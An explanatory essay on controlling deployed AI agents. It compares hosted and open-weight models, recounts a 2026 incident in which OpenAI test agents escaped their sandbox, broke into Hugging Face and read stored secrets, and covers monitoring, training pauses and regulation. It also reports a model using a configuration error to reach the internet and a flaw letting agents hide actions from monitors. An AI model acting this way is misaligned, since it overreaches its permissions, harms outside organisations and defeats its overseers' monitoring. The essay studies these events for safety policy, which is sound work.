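Suppose a software company could sell one of three products to the pesticide factory and thousands of other firms. The first, a narrow model, reads invoices and flags suspicious ones, while an accountant makes the payments. The second, a hosted agent, orders and pays for supplies and runs on the software company's computers. The third, a downloadable agent, is the same program as the second, but customers copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it on their own machines.

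| | Narrow hosted model | Hosted agent | Downloadable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Days, because the accountant sees every result | Days or weeks, because the company has logs but the agent does many things | Unknown, because the company has no logs |
| Correction time | Hours | Hours to stop the agent, longer to repair what it did | As long as each user takes to install a fix |
| Cost of withdrawal | The accountant checks invoices herself | The factory has to hire or retrain buyers | The same, if the user agrees to stop |
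| Dependence | Low | High, once the staff have forgotten how to buy supplies | High, but not on the company |
| Recall | Complete | Complete for the agent, but not for its payments | Impossible |

These entries are judgements, but none depends on how likely the system is to go wrong. The narrow model is at least as good as the others on every row, so a factory that only wants to catch forgeries can choose it without deciding which row matters most. A factory that wants a system to order its supplies needs one of the agents.

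Suppose fraudsters find a way to make the agent write convincing false invoices, which cost other firms £50,000 a day. If the agent is hosted, the software company notices in its logs after 10 days and takes 2 more to fix the fault, so the total loss is

12 × £50,000 = £600,000.

If the agent is downloadable, honest users install the fix but the fraudsters keep the old version. If the victims take six months to learn to recognise the false invoices, the loss is

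183 × £50,000 = £9.15 million,

about fifteen times as much. The company couldn't reduce this loss by writing the fix sooner, because the people causing the harm would still refuse it.

The table also assumes that nobody steals the hosted agent's weights. Carlucci and colleagues write that typical protections are designed to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not foreign states. After a theft, the company would be in much the same position as if it had released the weights itself.

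### Released weights and what the table leaves out

Weights are a file, so people can copy them at almost no cost and run them without contacting the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once a developer has published them, nobody can withdraw every copy or ensure that each one gets safety updates. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A published model is both persistent and mobile in von Gleich's terms. Most users will move to a better model within a few years, but fraudsters can keep using an old one if it is good enough for their purposes.

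A developer can host its model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published. This is a reason to delay publication if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime, for example by monitoring misuse of the hosted version for six months.

The table omits the benefits to society of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* says they help research, including research on safety, and make it easier for outsiders to find flaws. A factory that runs the agent itself can also keep using it if the software company raises its prices or goes bankrupt. A regulator who relied only on the table would always prefer hosting, however large these benefits were.

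The extra harm from a release also depends on what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report* describes wide agreement that assessors should compare an open release with existing alternatives. If fraudsters can already download an equally good agent from someone else, keeping this one private would prevent almost none of the £9.15 million loss.

However, comparing each release only with the previous ones can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that raises yearly fraud losses by 5%. Each company can say that its own model made little difference, but together the models have raised losses by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists this kind of accumulation among assessors' unsolved problems.

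### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the activity to a model it had built for internal research and never meant to release. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out when each company learned what had happened.

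| Date | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they are | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds that agents have attacked its own internal systems and starts cancelling the passwords involved | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that the same agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 |
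| 21 July | OpenAI makes a public statement | 10 |

OpenAI took eight days to find the problem in its own systems and one more to connect it with Hugging Face. On the same day, 20 July, it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, so most of the delay was in detection.

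Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. A regulator who had banned open-weight models because of their scores in the table would have denied Hugging Face this tool.

OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. A 2026 Axios headline reads *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The agents had begun to exchange messages during training that started in May and June, although OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between them in many of the test environments. OpenAI also concludes in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable monitor but wasn't using it where the agents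 were running.

The table compares only ways to supply customers, which the breach shows is too narrow. The model had no customers, so it would have looked easier to withdraw than any of the three products. A regulator who screened only products on sale would not have examined it. OpenAI could stop the model, but it couldn't undo the break-in or be sure that nobody had kept what the agents had read.

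### What the training pauses show

OpenAI then tightened its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors the agents' actions and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

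An hour is much better than eight days, but a hundred agents that each act every ten seconds would take 36,000 actions in that hour, so some actions still need to be limited in advance. Detection may also get harder. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, and OpenAI warns that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor". A later model could therefore score worse on detection time even if its permissions stay the same.

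In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI said it wanted time to bring its safeguards up to its own standards, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes it as saying it "incurred great cost".

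In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

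During the September pause in training, OpenAI set other agents to attack its defences, and they found flaws that nobody had known about, including ways to reach the internet. Like the owner of the forest, the company gained by waiting because what it learned changed what it did next.

The two pauses show that a developer can stop training and start again within weeks, but not that it could withdraw a product as easily. OpenAI kept its products running throughout, so no customer had to do without an agent. Eleven days without the purchasing agent could stop production at the pesticide factory if the factory's former buyers had left.

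OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when the repairs were good enough. It had asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In October the two groups reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so correction continued long after it had stopped the original model.

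### What rules ask for

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, before they rely on safeguards and instructions. Chemical engineers who practise inherently safer design use the same order. But the article covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so it leaves out ignorance, much as EFSA's guidance does. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which an inspector can test without knowing how often anyone will need it.

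Both articles apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants, so they probably would not cover the purchasing agent. They are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the law, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

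Guidance for agents is more specific but mostly voluntary. In 2026 developers, officials, academics and other contributors from 13 countries agreed on principles that include least privilege and interruptibility. Under their version of least privilege, an agent's permissions change with the task. The purchasing agent might have permission to pay one supplier only until the invoice is settled. Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions without the agent interfering. Reversal is the hardest part, because the factory can cancel an order but can't unsend an email that revealed its prices.

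Limiting the agents to the permissions they needed, known as least privilege, would have helped in July. Axios reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, on OpenAI's own systems. With fewer permissions, they would have found fewer secrets, whatever they were trying to do. OpenAI has since reduced its systems' permanent permissions.

California's SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Such a deadline shortens the time between discovery and correction but not the time before discovery, which was the longer part of the delay in July.

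Some researchers want developers to present a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set an acceptable level of risk and require developers to prove that their risk is below it. They suggest several kinds of evidence, including an experiment in which a novice trains an AI system by giving it feedback and an expert then checks whether the system has learned the task or only what pleases the novice.

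A safety case can rest on a design limit instead of a probability. The factory can argue that its agent will never lose more than £5,000 because the account never holds more, and an inspector can check the account. The evidence for broader claims is thinner. Carlucci and colleagues quote a 2026 risk report in which the AI developer Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. A regulator could ask for that evaluation before accepting the investigations as a safeguard.

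### Can anyone judge an AI system before testing it?

Critics can object that AI systems have no property like a chemical's half-life, which a chemist can estimate before anyone has made the molecule. A developer knows a model's planned size and training data, but can't tell from these whether the model will be able to break into computers. The July breach strengthens the objection, because OpenAI had designed many of the test environments to be isolated, and the agents got around the isolation.

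The objection is convincing against judging a model by its plans alone, but weaker against judging the arrangements around it. Before training starts, a developer knows whether it will publish the weights, which accounts and networks the agent will reach, who will read the logs and who can stop the agent. The developer can screen these arrangements at that point, again after testing the model, and whenever it installs a new model.

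Developers can also prepare for capabilities they haven't confirmed. In August OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra, a model it had not yet released, because the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI only had to decide that it could no longer rule this out, not how probable it was.

Screening by design works best with limits that hold whatever the AI can do, such as a small bank balance. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, holds only if the agent can't find a flaw in it, and OpenAI's own tests showed that agents could find one. An inspector should therefore count a sandbox as an active safeguard rather than an inherent one, and ask what would happen if it failed.

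### Will competition reward systems that are harder to control?

If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computing, a company that spends £100 million on computing pays another £20 million to monitor all of it, which a less careful rival can spend on a larger model. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that customers face the same pressure. AI systems are cheap to copy and build into daily work, so organisations that want to save time and money give them more decisions and gradually reduce human review.

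Countries compete too. According to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, President Trump responded to the calls for restraint around the September pause by saying that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was well ahead of China. He said it would stay ahead.

Shu and Wei reply that people can stay in charge without making every decision, as long as no AI system may make irreversible decisions, control critical resources directly or expand its own permissions without outside approval. Regulators could enforce these three limits without predicting everything a system might do. But Shu and Wei's proof assumes that the limits stay in place, and competition is a reason to expect companies to weaken them.

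Competition sometimes favours controllable designs, because many firms hesitate to buy agents they consider unreliable or insecure. A supplier can win these customers with spending limits and a good stop button. The July breach was expensive for OpenAI too, which gives its rivals a reason to avoid a similar one. However, customers mainly pay to protect themselves. The factory would pay to limit its own losses, but it has little reason to pay for a limit that protects a company like Hugging Face.

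A legal requirement protects outsiders better, because a company can't then gain an advantage over its domestic rivals by dropping the control. Inspectors can also check a list of permissions more easily than an estimate of catastrophic risk. The requirement would be hardest to apply to downloadable models from abroad. If one country forbids companies from publishing the weights of a certain kind of agent and another allows it, a fraudster in the first country can download the agent from the second.
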